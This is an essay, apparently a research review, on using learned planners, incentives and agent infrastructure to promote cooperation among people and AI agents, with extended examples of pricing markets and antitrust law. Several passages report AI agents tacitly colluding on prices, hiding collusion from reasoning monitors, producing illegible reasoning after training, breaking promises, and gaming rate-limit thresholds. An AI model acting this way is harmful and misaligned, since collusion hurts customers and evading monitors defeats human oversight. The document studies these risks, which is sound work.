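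To give their planner enough practice, Koster and colleagues first recorded people playing 537 games, mostly under various mixtures of equal and proportional shares. They trained neural networks to imitate these players by using the offers, the previous returns and the size of the pool to predict how much a person would return. They then trained the planner with these virtual players to maximize the total that players kept.

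The first test involved 640 new people in groups of four, with 40 groups under the planner and 40 under each of the three fixed rules. Players kept about 150% more in total under the planner than under proportional shares, the best of the fixed rules. Inequality was also lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 instead of just under 0.4. The coefficient was about 0.1 under equal shares, largely because everyone ended up with little. Under the planner, 65% of games lasted to the end, and more than half of those still had all four players.

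The planner typically excluded players who returned nothing for between one and five rounds, then made them a generous offer so that they could start returning units again. It divided the pool more equally when the pool was large and favored the players who returned most when it was small.

These results show that a planner can learn from imitations of people and still succeed with real ones. However, this planner had unusual power. It controlled the resource itself, so it needed no budget, and nobody could earn anything without the planner. A platform that sells access to a service may have similar control, but a regulator offering bonuses to job applicants wouldn't.

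### A simpler rule that players preferred

Koster and colleagues then wrote a rule that imitates the planner. Each player gets a weighted average of an equal share and a proportional share. The weight on the equal share depends on the pool's size, *R*:

$$w=\left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22}$$

The researchers chose the exponent by trying many values on the virtual players. The table shows what the rule offers a player who returned nothing in the previous round.

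| Pool | Weight on equal shares | Offer |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 50 |
| 190 | 32% | 15 |
| 180 | 10% | 4 |
| 150 | 0.2% | Less than 0.1 |

Defectors therefore stay out until the pool is nearly full, and then receive enough to take part properly.

In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the planner, with less inequality. After Koster and colleagues retrained the planner on 990 games, players earned somewhat more under it than under the rule, but still less equally. Players clearly preferred the rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play under it again. But the comparison favored the rule, because its players had read how it worked, while the planner's players had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

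In the final experiment, groups played three games in a row. Earnings rose from the first game to the third under the retrained planner and fell under proportional shares. So people were learning to do better under the planner, though three games may be too few for them to find ways to exploit it. All the participants were from the UK or the US.

### A planner that has to win votes

The planner's goal can also come from the players. In Koster, Balaguer and colleagues' *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), one player received ten coins each round and three others received between two and ten. All four could keep their coins or contribute them to a fund, which grew by 60% before the planner divided it. Players tried two ways of dividing the fund, each for ten rounds, and voted for the one they wanted to use again. The researchers trained the planner on virtual players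 to win as many votes as possible, then tested it on real people.

| Alternative | Planner's share of the vote |
|---|---|
| Equal shares | 66.2% |
| Shares proportional to coins contributed | 60.8% |
| Shares proportional to the fraction of one's own coins contributed | 54.5% |
| Human referees | 63.3% |
| A planner trained on rational players | 57.2% |

The human referees had practiced for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote. The winning planner mostly paid people according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed, which favored poorer players, but it returned almost nothing to anyone who contributed less than about half.

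The last row matters most for premise 4. The rival planner had trained on programs that maximized their own earnings, as the learners in earlier experiments did. When coins were unequal, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who were a majority of the voters. With real people, the richest player soon stopped contributing, which left even the poorer players worse off. When everyone had the same number of coins, the two planners were about equally popular. Self-interested programs may therefore represent people well enough in simple, equal settings but poorly where fairness is in dispute. An early version of Zheng and colleagues' work on taxes also included a test on human volunteers, but Tacchetti and colleagues call its results equivocal.

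### Predicting behavior under a rule that doesn't exist yet

Training a planner on imitations of people creates a circular problem, which Tacchetti and colleagues describe as a general paradox. Designing a good mechanism requires a good model of how people will behave under it, but no one can observe that behavior until the mechanism exists. The virtual players have learned from people who faced older and perhaps worse mechanisms.

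The problem isn't always serious. Koster and colleagues' virtual players accurately predicted the results of the simpler rule, although none of their training data came from it. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitation can miss a whole group's move from one equilibrium to another. Their example is the telephone, which spread suddenly once enough people had one. The Stag Hunt has a similar threshold. If a model were trained only on groups that cooperated less than half the time, cooperation would fall in all of its training data, and the model might predict that it always will.

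*HCMD-zero*, by Balaguer, Köster and colleagues (2022), tackles the circularity by alternating between people and simulation. It uses the same game and begins with a planner that divides the fund at random:

1. New groups of people play two games under the current planner and vote for the one they preferred. The planner is the same both times, so the games differ only because people happened to play differently.
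2. Virtual players learn to imitate the contributions and votes recorded so far.
3. The planner competes against a copy of itself for the virtual players' votes, and improves.
4. The improved planner goes back to step 1.

After seven rounds, the planner had stopped improving. It had learned a policy similar to that of the 2022 Democratic AI planner from about a quarter as many games. It won 54.3% of real votes against the strongest fixed rule, which narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance. People's behavior changed along with the planner. Virtual players trained on data from the first two rounds predicted contributions in the fourth round less accurately than those trained on the first three.

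The study cost about $40,000 and used 1,656 people, who had to play under planners that were still learning. This does little harm when a few coins are at stake, but Balaguer and colleagues say their method can be used only where such experiments are safe. People might also try to influence the result. A rich player who knew that the planner was still learning could hold back contributions until it offered better terms. Tacchetti and colleagues note that the training process does not guarantee protection against this.

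### Exploiting a cooperative machine

In all these experiments, the players were human and only the planner was a machine. In practice, people will also meet machines as players. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of AI agents that negotiate on Walmart's behalf with human suppliers.

Some people exploit cooperative AI partners. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) used a trust game in which the second player chose between 70 points each and 100 points for themselves and none for their partner. In the US, 75% of second players chose the equal split after a human had trusted them, but only 34% did after an AI had. In Japan the figures were 66% and 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. Fear of being exploited can't explain the American result,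 because second players already knew that their partner had cooperated. Guilt may be part of the explanation. People who had exploited the AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average in the US and 2.5 in Japan, on a scale from 0 to 6.

Players in that experiment met only once, so the AI couldn't retaliate. Wang and colleagues also gave people a new partner in every round, but let the two exchange messages before playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. The 1,152 participants cooperated less with language-model agents that always cooperated than with other people. They cooperated about as much with "fair" agents as with people. The fair agents gave slightly more weight to their own interest than to the common interest and sometimes broke promises. Human cooperation was highest where agents broke a few promises. This is only a correlation, and the fair agents also argued their case differently, so the result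 doesn't justify building agents that lie.

When the same partners meet repeatedly, machines can do much better. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, paired people with GPT-5.2 in a Prisoner's Dilemma with an 80% chance of another round after each one. People cooperated in 49% of rounds without any communication and in 84% when they could chat before the first round. They ran the sessions with and without chat at different universities, though with similar students. Chatting before every round raised cooperation hardly any further. In that condition, people cooperated at least as much with GPT-5.2 as with another person. When cooperation broke down, the human had almost always defected first.

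GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, so people had a reason not to exploit it. Rewarding agents for cooperating unconditionally would remove this reason, so a planner would have to give people incentives as well, or reward agents for reciprocating instead.

How people treat a machine also depends on what they know about it. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023, *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*) found that participants reciprocated substantially more when they knew that a human would receive the machine's earnings. A platform might therefore protect Alice's agent just by telling people that it acts for her. But simply revealing that a partner is a bot can reduce cooperation, as it did for one cooperative bot described in the review *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026).

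Labelling a player as an AI or a human may matter less in a group. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) put three people and one scripted bot in a public goods game and showed them only the group's total contribution. Calling the bot an AI instead of a human changed people's contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100. However, players who see only the total can't tell who is free-riding, so they can't reward or punish anyone in particular.

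### Fines and goodwill

Incentives could backfire on people through what economists call crowding out, which can't happen with a simple learner. Suppose Alice would gain 1 by defecting but cooperates because she values treating others well at 1.5. If a fine makes her think of defection as something she can pay for, this goodwill may disappear. She would then cooperate only if the fine were larger than 1, so a fine of 0.5 would make her defect.

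Crowding out would be a particular problem for a planner like Baumann and colleagues', which finds a good incentive by increasing it in small steps. The first small fine would make Alice cooperate less, so the planner would move away from fines, even though a fine of 2 would have worked. And if her goodwill didn't return when the fine ended, she would then need an incentive to cooperate, which she hadn't needed before.

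*Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners* (Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence on how people respond to penalties. Nearly 2,000 people played a public goods game in groups of four for 20 rounds. Everyone was human, but the experimenters told some players that their partners were machines, and those players contributed less. Letting players punish each other raised contributions in both kinds of group, even though they used only 2–4% of their opportunities to punish. If the penalties also reduced goodwill, that effect was smaller than the deterrent effect.

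Rewards alone also raised contributions, but players who believed they were facing machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing how little they could give and still be rewarded. They did not do this when punishment was also possible, and then contributed about as much as players who knew their partners were human. Makovi and colleagues noticed this pattern only after seeing the data, so it needs another test.

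These penalties came from other players, and the option to punish lasted for the whole game. The experiment therefore can't show how people respond to a planner's fine or what they do after the fine ends. People may also be less willing to accept punishment from a real machine. *Trust within human-machine collectives depends on the perceived consensus about cooperative norms* reports that bots gain less trust than people do by helping others and punishing those who don't.

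### Groups of people and agents

Most experiments with an outside planner have had only one kind of player.

| Experiments | Players | Source of incentives or information |
|---|---|---|
| Baumann and colleagues; Yang and colleagues | Learning programs | A trained planner |
| Tewolde and colleagues; Ng and Shen | Language models | Rules chosen by the experimenters |
| Koster and colleagues; Balaguer and colleagues | People | A trained planner |
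| Makovi and colleagues | People, some of whom believed they faced machines | The other players |
| Wang and colleagues; Anwar and Georgalos | People paired with language models | The players' own messages |

None of these experiments had a trained planner steer people and AI agents together, and averaging the results for people and for agents probably wouldn't predict how a mixed group would behave. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), where people and agents had to agree on how to describe things, groups didn't change steadily from human-like to agent-like as the share of agents grew. In *The art of compensation*, groups of three people and three AI agents had to contribute enough to avoid a shared risk. Agents of this kind had previously succeeded at the task. The mixed groups were no more successful than all-human groups, but the people in them earned more,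 perhaps because they left more of the contributing to the agents.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, gave people and agents the same message. Players chose between two identical roads that slowed as more players used them. Every trip took 60 minutes if the players split evenly. Fifty agents built on GPT-5.4 mini averaged 64 minutes when a daily message named the road that had been less crowded the day before. When the experimenters added a warning that many drivers might switch to that road, about 96% of the agents took the other one, and the average rose to 95 minutes. An agent could have saved 69 minutes by switching alone, but few did. All-human groups given the same warning stayed close to an even split.

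In mixed groups of 15 agents and 5 people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. The agents' trips averaged 80 minutes, and the people's averaged 44. This shows that one message can push people and agents in opposite directions, and a planner's incentive might do the same. The game isn't a social dilemma, though, because nobody gains by leaving an even split.

If each of those agents had been choosing a road for a commuter, the people who delegated would have traveled almost twice as long as those who chose for themselves. They would probably have taken the decision back or changed their agents' instructions. Ezaki and colleagues' participants couldn't do either, because the experimenters decided which seats had agents. The experiment therefore can't show how people would use agents in a social dilemma. Someone who would feel guilty about exploiting another person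 might feel less guilty about letting an agent do it. If so, delegation would reduce cooperation even if the agent followed its instructions, and the planner would have to change what people ask their agents to do.

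## Whose welfare counts, and who should hold the planner's power

Premise 5 is that an outside party can have a legitimate goal and hold its power legitimately. In many experiments so far, the goal was to maximize the sum of the players' rewards. That is a reasonable start if a game affects nobody else, but many real games also affect customers or neighbors who are not players.

### A planner that would run a cartel

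Suppose two petrol stations each have a pricing agent that can charge $7 or $4 for a can of fuel. Each can costs the station $2. Twelve customers would pay up to $9 for one, and eight more would pay up to $5. Customers go to the cheaper station, or split equally between the two if the prices match.

If both stations charge $7, only the first twelve customers buy, and each station makes $30. If both charge $4, all twenty buy, and each station makes $20. If one charges $4 and the other charges $7, the cheaper station makes $40 and the other makes nothing. For the stations, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating means keeping the price high. In the table, a customer's gain is the most they would have paid minus the price.

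| | Both charge $7 | Both charge $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Stations' profits | $60 | $40 |
| Customers' gains | $24 | $68 |
| Total | $84 | $108 |

A planner that counts only the stations' welfare would want to stop them undercutting each other. A fine of just over $20 for undercutting would make $7 the better price for each station, whatever the other charged. A planner that also counts customers' welfare would prefer $4, and could leave the stations alone because competition already leads them to that price.

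The verdict reverses only because eight customers stop buying at $7. Each of them values a can at $3 more than it costs to supply, so the total falls by $24. The other twelve pay $3 more each, but this just moves $36 from customers to stations. If those twelve were the only customers, the total would be $84 at either price, and a planner maximizing it would not object to the cartel.

### Fairness among the players

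A sum can also hide a very unequal outcome among the players themselves. In one experiment in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, a language model wrote a program to control ten agents in a river world, where apples grow only if agents clean the water. A second AI, given one of two goals, kept improving the first one's instructions and tools.

When Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a program to maximize the group's total score, the group earned about 3,200 points per game, but the worst-off agent lost 211. The programs typically made the same agents clean every time. When the goal was to maximize the worst-off agent's score, that score rose to 290, mainly because agents took turns cleaning, and the group still earned about 3,160. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same change of goal reduced the group's total more, from about 3,120 to 2,570. One program controlled all ten agents, so none could refuse its turn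 to clean, as a self-interested agent might.

Adding up rewards also requires a common scale. Multiplying all of an agent's rewards by ten doesn't change which actions are best for it, so its developer can choose almost any scale. But the multiplication would make a planner that adds up rewards give this agent ten times as much weight. Money provides a common unit, though a dollar usually matters more to a poor user than to a rich one.

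Baumann mentions an alternative from bargaining theory, the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains over having no agreement. If no agreement is worth 0 to both players, a split of 4 and 0 gives a product of 0, while a split of 2 and 2 gives 4. Rescaling one player's rewards multiplies every product by the same number, so the best outcome stays the same. However, the product still leaves out customers. If the petrol stations would make nothing without an agreement, the product is 900 at the high price and 400 at the low one, so the solution favors the high price.

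Others prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Baumann warns that cooperation can fail because the two sides have different ideas of fairness, even if both know all the payoffs. A planner who picks a formula is therefore still making a moral choice.

### Agents that learn to keep prices high

Sellers' agents may form something like a cartel without any planner. Simple algorithms can learn to cooperate in self-play, and language models can learn to keep prices high within a few hundred rounds. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two agents built on GPT-4 set prices for rival firms, with instructions to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw the other's past prices but couldn't send messages.

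Fish and colleagues ran 21 markets of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions, and both sets led to prices above the competitive level. One set included a statement that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. The other had a repeated statement of the importance of profit instead, and led to higher prices and almost as much total profit as a monopolist would make. When the researchers replaced some agents' notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, those agents charged more. The researchers report that their main results also hold with GPT-5.2.

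The threat of a price war works like the threat of retaliation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Suppose a petrol station that undercuts its rival once gains $10 now, but both prices then stay at $4 forever and it loses $10 in every later round. Keeping the price at $7 is worthwhile if the station values each round at least half as much as the one before. If one owner needs money soon and values later rounds less than that, that station will undercut, and a patient rival can't keep the price up alone. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) uses a similar model to predict that differences in patience make high prices harder to sustain.

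Outcomes also depend on what the agents can see. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market where all customers go to the cheapest seller. They ran every pairing of seven ordinary learning algorithms for 10 million rounds. Prices ended close to cost in 20 of the 21 pairings that didn't include UCB, an algorithm that favors options it has tried less. Two copies of UCB kept the price 93% of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

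Language-model agents kept prices high when they set a price every round after reading the full history, including the rival's prices. Prices fell close to cost when the agents instead saw summaries of their own results and updated a plan every 25 rounds. In a market with less similar products, Bichler and colleagues changed these features one at a time. Hiding the rival's prices and summarizing the history made the most difference, although results varied widely across the five runs of each version. A platform could therefore lower prices by showing sellers' agents less information. This would be hard if customers need to compare prices, because the agents could look at the same public listings.

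Evidence from real markets also suggests that interaction between pricing algorithms affects margins. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins at German petrol stations rose when both stations in a local pair adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If better demand forecasts explained the rise, a single adopter should have benefited as well.

### What US competition law covers

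The allegations in the Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) describe something close to a planner that serves only the players. Hotel guests say that casino hotels in Atlantic City fed private data on prices and occupancy into one vendor's software, which recommended a price to each hotel. The hotels could override these recommendations, but the vendor allegedly scored each hotel on how often it did so, and the hotels accepted 90% of the recommendations. The guests say that in 2022 the hotels rented 5% fewer rooms than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them.

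No court has decided whether this is true. The appeals court ruled only that the claim was plausible enough to proceed. Another appeals court had upheld the dismissal of a similar case from Nevada, and the Supreme Court declined to review that decision in April 2026.

The law behind both cases, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, requires an agreement, and similar pricing alone isn't enough to prove one. According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), courts are beginning to let claims proceed only if competitors allegedly pooled private data through the software. Firms using agents like those in Fish and colleagues' experiment would probably escape liability under this test, because the agents saw only each other's prices and weren't told to collude.

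California has had its own rules on pricing algorithms since January 2026. They apply to users and distributors of algorithms that have at least two users and draw on competitors' data, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *California's Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*. The Justice Department is also considering criminal charges. Daniel Glad, a department official, said in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, "'The model did it' is not compliance." The department had not yet brought a criminal case over a pricing algorithm, according to Hogan Lovells' *DOJ antitrust official lays out criminal enforcement playbook for algorithmic pricing cases*.

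A planner with good intentions could conflict with the same rules. Baumann and colleagues' planner uses information about every player's payoffs to influence all their actions. If the players were competing firms, the planner could closely resemble the software in Atlantic City.

People can disagree about whether an agreement is cooperation or collusion. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that AI users have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of restraining competition by publicly agreeing to slow AI development. Someone who thinks these companies are in a dangerous race could see the same agreement as the solution to a social dilemma.

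### Gaming the planner

Even a planner that counts everyone's welfare has to rely on some measure of it. Participants may try to sway a planner that is still learning, like the rich player who holds back contributions, or exploit the finished mechanism, like the simulated agents that moved income between tax years. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this weakness to the way carefully altered pictures can fool image classifiers. They think someone could train a participant to disrupt a learned mechanism.

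A good score can also hide a bad outcome when nobody is trying to cheat. One method in *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* produced a river world in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was perfect, but the group lost about 2,870 points. A planner that measured only equality would have rated this outcome as highly as one in which the group was both fair and prosperous.

One precaution is to make sure that whatever is being scored cannot change the scoring. In the same study, the AI that redesigned the instructions could not edit the evaluation code. The study's own inspection of the final designs from all 12 main runs found no gaming. This doesn't show that self-interested users would also refrain from gaming, since they would have more to gain from it.

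A planner could also read the agents' reasoning, but this is a weak safeguard. Bichler and colleagues cite research in which agents kept prices high even though their written reasoning showed no sign of collusion.

### Votes, opaque rules and rule by algorithm

A planner could let the participants choose its goal, as the planner that competed for votes did. But this doesn't settle who should have a vote. If only the two petrol stations voted, for example, both would choose a planner that fined undercutting.

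Even if everyone affected can vote, a majority may favor itself at a minority's expense. Suppose one rule gives each of four players 10, and another gives three of them 11 and the fourth nothing. The second rule wins three votes to one, although it lowers the total from 40 to 33. Tacchetti and colleagues, some of whom worked on the vote-seeking planner, raise this concern about their own method. They suggest choosing the voters more carefully, improving the voting rule, or selecting representatives by lot. They also acknowledge that training on votes leaves out deliberation, institutions and political leadership.

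People also have reason to distrust a policy that nobody can explain to them. Some researchers have published their code, or given a planner no memory so that its policy would be easier to describe. A readable substitute sometimes works well, as when players preferred Koster and colleagues' simple rule to the original planner. But Tacchetti and colleagues warn that there may be a fundamental trade-off between a planner's power and its transparency.

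They also discuss the fear of "algocracy", in which machines rather than voters decide society's rules. They describe the research as mostly proof of concept and report that practitioners don't consider such mechanisms ready for real use, especially for tasks like redistributing wealth.

One reply is that platforms already set rules of this kind. Applicants on the hiring platform Greenhouse can flag one top choice a month, a limit the company set without their vote. Tacchetti and colleagues similarly argue that these ethical problems arise whenever data or algorithms shape policy.

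The alternative to a planner is usually a platform with rules of its own, as this reply says, but that doesn't show that either one's power is legitimate. A trained planner could make the problem worse. Anyone can understand Greenhouse's rule and complain about it. If a planner adjusted its payments to each user every day, users might never find out what others had been offered, which would make it hard to object.

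### Dividing the planner's power

*Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) draws on the philosopher Thomas Hobbes to describe a gap in authorization. When Alice authorizes an agent to bargain for her, its deals bind her as if she had made them herself. But when thousands of agents bargain, they also settle on going prices and standard terms that nobody authorized, and Alice's agent has to work within them.

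Hobbes proposed a single sovereign as the remedy for disorder, but Baronchelli thinks we are more likely to get a few platforms that each govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. On this view, it would be better to divide powers among different institutions, as in markets. Anyone harmed by the combined actions of many agents should be able to reach someone with the authority to remedy the harm.

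For the petrol stations, a legislature could decide that customers' welfare counts, a platform could run the incentives, an independent auditor could check what happened to prices, and a court could hear customers' complaints. Part of this division of roles already exists. Mondaq's *Collusion by Code* describes a November 2025 settlement under which the pricing-software firm RealPage still runs its tool but can't use real-time, granular pricing data.

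Dividing power slows decisions, and agents can do a lot of damage in an hour. The platform would therefore need permission to act at once within fixed limits, such as a maximum fine, and the other bodies could review its decisions later.

### Groups that govern themselves

Some groups can do without an outside planner. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that write and enforce their own rules for shared resources such as fisheries and pastures. Users of a fishery often know who is overfishing before any official does, and they suffer if they choose bad rules. But Baumann cites a broad analysis of shared resources that found no universal solution, including self-government.

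The agents in *CoopEval* governed themselves on a small scale by proposing contracts and voting on them. Rules like these are easier to enforce when members know each other and expect to stay. On an open platform, agents can defect, leave, and return under a new name.

Self-government also doesn't protect outsiders. A cartel, for example, can write its own rules and enforce them well while harming its customers. Self-government is therefore most appropriate when the users of a resource bear nearly all the harm from misusing it. This is nearly true of the two repair shops whose agents slow down a shared parts service. The shops could agree on a limit to their agents' use of the service, and an outside body would need to check only that the agreement didn't extend to repair prices.

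### Preventing conflict between future agents

Baumann's case for this research rests largely on the danger of conflict. Technology has solved many of the problems nature causes and may eventually solve most of the rest, but it has been much less successful at resolving conflicts of interest. If powerful AI agents carried out threats against each other, the result could be far worse than high prices or a flood of job applications. Better mechanisms could make such escalation less likely, and even a small reduction in the risk might justify considerable effort and expense.

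More intelligent agents won't necessarily avoid conflict. Baumann points out that people are good at many things and still fight wars, and lists several reasons why cooperation fails. The remedies below are suggestions for testing how much central power it takes to solve each problem.

| Reason for conflict | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| The sides can't credibly commit to a deal | A contract enforcer or mediator |
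| They have made incompatible commitments | A shared procedure for making commitments |
| They disagree about what is fair | An arbitrator they accept in advance |
| They have false beliefs about each other | Inspections and disclosure |
| One side wants to harm the other | Policing |

The first four remedies can work by consent, and different institutions could provide them. Policing requires power over agents that haven't consented, but not control of everyone's rewards. Baumann's argument therefore supports better rules more clearly than it supports a central planner.

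A central planner could even add to the danger, because control of it would be worth fighting for. Suppose, using invented numbers, that better rules with power divided among several bodies would reduce the chance of a disastrous conflict from 2% to 1%. A central planner would reduce it to 0.5% but add a 1% chance that someone would seize the planner and do equal harm. The total risk would then be about 1.5%, lower than with no intervention but higher than with divided power. Anyone who favors a central planner to prevent conflict therefore has to argue that the risk of capture is smaller than the extra protection it offers over divided power.

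The existing experiments provide little evidence about either risk. When Baumann and colleagues' agents fail to cooperate, they miss out on a few points, and they can't make threats or seize control of the planner. The planner in these games also learns by trial and error, and it couldn't learn to prevent disastrous conflicts that way.

The worst conflicts might also be between states or other powerful parties that no existing planner can control. Baumann suggests that individuals may sometimes do best by creating an institution to act as their planner. But rivals would have to agree on its goal and trust it with power over them, which would already require much of the cooperation they need the planner to provide.

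## What deployed agents and their platforms would need

Premise 6 is that developers and platforms can build deployed systems so that outside incentives work. To this end, Baumann and colleagues recommended in 2018 making agents' intentions as transparent as possible and providing simple, cheap ways to reward or punish them. Their own experiments also relied on other features, which the software running the games supplied.

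| What a planner needs | How the 2018 experiments supplied it |
|---|---|
| To see what agents do | The game passed every move to the planner |
| To link actions to a lasting identity | The same players took part throughout, and none could return under a new name |
| To deliver an incentive that changes behavior | The game added each payment to the reward the agent was learning to increase |
| To have authority over agents with different owners | The experimenters ran every agent |

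Contracts, reputation records and other rules that need no budget still need most of this.

### What an agent has to reveal

Owners have good reasons to keep their agents' intentions private. If Alice's purchasing agent reveals that she would pay $100 for a printer, sellers have little reason to quote her $70. An agent that discloses which services it uses also shows attackers where to plant instructions for it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe this danger in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, which proposes shared systems for identifying agents, shaping their interactions and undoing the harm they cause.

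A planner can often manage with less information. To stop an agent from flooding sellers with requests, for example, it needs to know how many requests the agent sends, but not why. In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that could let an agent prove its user has enough money without revealing the balance.

Intentions matter more when the same action can be innocent or harmful. Two shops may raise their prices together because they are colluding or because their costs rose. Reid and colleagues suggest monitoring agents' written reasoning in such cases, but warn that training agents against what the monitor finds would encourage them to collude in less visible ways. Training for performance may also make the reasoning harder to read. They point to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, which discusses the model's tendency to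 produce illegible reasoning after such training.

An outside certifier could vouch for an agent instead, but a careless one may do more harm than good. Chan and colleagues describe a company, then called TRUSTe, that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

### Seeing what agents do

A platform can log every request on its own site, but it can't always tell which come from agents. Chan and colleagues propose separate channels for agents, with looser limits than the human site so that agents have a reason to use them. They warned in 2025 that platforms might have little time to encourage agents to use these channels, because agents could soon learn to use ordinary web pages. By August 2026, Reid and colleagues considered disclosure unenforceable. An undeclared agent can use the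 human site, and capable agents increasingly defeat the puzzles meant to keep them out.

A rate limit that applies to everyone avoids this problem for flooding. If someone sends 200 requests a minute, the platform can slow them down without knowing whether they are human.

Agents are harder to follow across organisations because each organisation keeps its own logs. Organisations could sign their records cryptographically, but as Reid and colleagues point out, a signature shows only that an organisation stands by its record, not that the record is true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, finds that monitoring tools mostly operate inside individual systems. Developers could build logging to a common standard, but platforms would still have to agree to share the logs, which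 may contain private data about their users.

### An identity that lasts

Identification has advanced further. According to Casper and Mindermann, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signs every web request it sends, so sites can check that the request is genuine. The internet company Cloudflare helps sites check such signatures. Mastercard launched a system in Australia in January 2026 that lets shops and banks recognise when an agent has made a purchase for a cardholder.

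A signature that identifies the ChatGPT agent doesn't by itself show whether the same user sent the last thousand requests. People who run agents on their own computers may have nobody to issue them an identity. On Moltbook, a social network for agents, security researchers found only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, roughly 88 each.

The lasting identity has to belong to the user, because many agents exist only for a single task. Chan and colleagues compare this to license plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry. A trusted intermediary could keep the user's name private and release it only in certain circumstances, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. But the intermediary could suffer a data breach, and even the threat of exposure may discourage whistleblowers.

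A marketplace may not need to know Alice's name. An intermediary could give her a different permanent code for each marketplace, so that each one would recognise her when she came back, but the marketplaces couldn't combine their records about her. The drawback is that a ban from one marketplace wouldn't carry over to the others.

A state could set up a register of agents. In 2026, China's internet regulator called for one that would let people look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. Reid and colleagues suggest a government-funded standards body modeled on Let's Encrypt, which succeeded by giving websites the certificates they need for secure connections automatically and at no charge. Nobody had taken on this task for agents when they wrote.

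For many developers, adopting a shared identity standard resembles a Stag Hunt. An ID is useful only if others recognise it, so a developer gains little by going first but would want to stay once most others had joined. Outside funding might therefore be needed only at the start. However, owners who profit from anonymity would still gain by staying out.

### Making an incentive count

Platforms can already charge an agent's user, limit the agent's requests or suspend its account. But the agent may not adjust its behavior in response, because the platform usually doesn't control its training or instructions.

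Even a user who wants to respond to a fine may find it difficult. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a company authorises its purchasing agent to spend $20,000, then lowers the limit to $10,000 while the agent is negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a deal above the new limit. The same could happen to a user who tightens an agent's settings after a fine. Developers could prevent this by making agents check current fees and limits before every commitment. Users would also have to tell their agents to count fees as part of the price.

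Incentives must be cheap to deliver too. If a card payment costs 30 cents to process, a platform can't sensibly collect a 5-cent fee as a separate payment. It can instead deduct such fees from the user's prepaid balance.

### Authority over other people's agents

Reid and colleagues classify deployments by how much governance the agents share. A company that runs every agent can change any of them. When several organisations use one platform, the platform's authority comes from the terms they accept. On the open internet, no one has authority over all the agents, but an organisation can restrict its own agents or join others in following voluntary standards.

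Reid and colleagues want a shared framework to enforce prices, quotas or rationing, because they expect organisations that restrict their own agents to lose out quickly to those that don't. They also recommend that platforms keep secret the level of use at which they automatically slow or stop agents, because agents could otherwise game it. Secrecy makes sense for an emergency cutoff, but a fee has to be public because an agent can't take account of a price it doesn't know.

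Voluntary standards don't constrain agents that ignore them. Casper and Mindermann note, for example, that some popular agents ignore the "robots.txt" files in which websites state what automated visitors may access. Reid and colleagues add that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads across platforms, and that an operator who tried might lack legal protection. Governments could provide the authority to intervene, although the Australian study makes no policy recommendations.

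These gaps may not do much harm yet. Reid and colleagues found that few of the companies they consulted in mid-2026 were deliberately connecting agents to each other. They still argue for building shared systems early, because adding them once many agents are in operation could be expensive or impossible.

### A marketplace with too many requests

Suppose 100 buyers each use a purchasing agent in a marketplace. A restrained agent asks 5 sellers for quotes before each purchase. An agent that asks 200 finds its user a price $4 lower, but its extra requests delay the sellers' replies, which costs each of the other 99 buyers 10 cents, or $9.90 in total. If every agent asks 200, each buyer gains $4 per purchase and loses $9.90. The marketplace could respond with a fee, a reputation record or a contract.

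**A fee** of 5 cents per request would cost a flooding agent $9.75 more than a restrained one, which is close to the harm it does. The marketplace can count the requests it carries, and it hardly needs to know who sent them, because 200 requests cost $10 whether they come from one account or forty. If it gave each account five free requests per purchase, it would need to know which accounts belong to the same user, because a user with forty accounts could send all 200 for free.

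A flat fee's effect on behavior is likely to fail first, because an agent told only to find the lowest price may ignore the charges, as the repair shops' agents might. Payment in advance at least makes the agent stop when its balance runs out.

The first problem with **a reputation record** is that a user can escape it by opening a new account. Suppose sellers stop answering an agent after it has flooded them before each of three purchases. Its user has gained $12 by then and can start again with a clean record. To prevent this, a new account would have to cost more than $12, perhaps as a deposit that the user forfeits by flooding. Honest newcomers would have to pay the deposit too.

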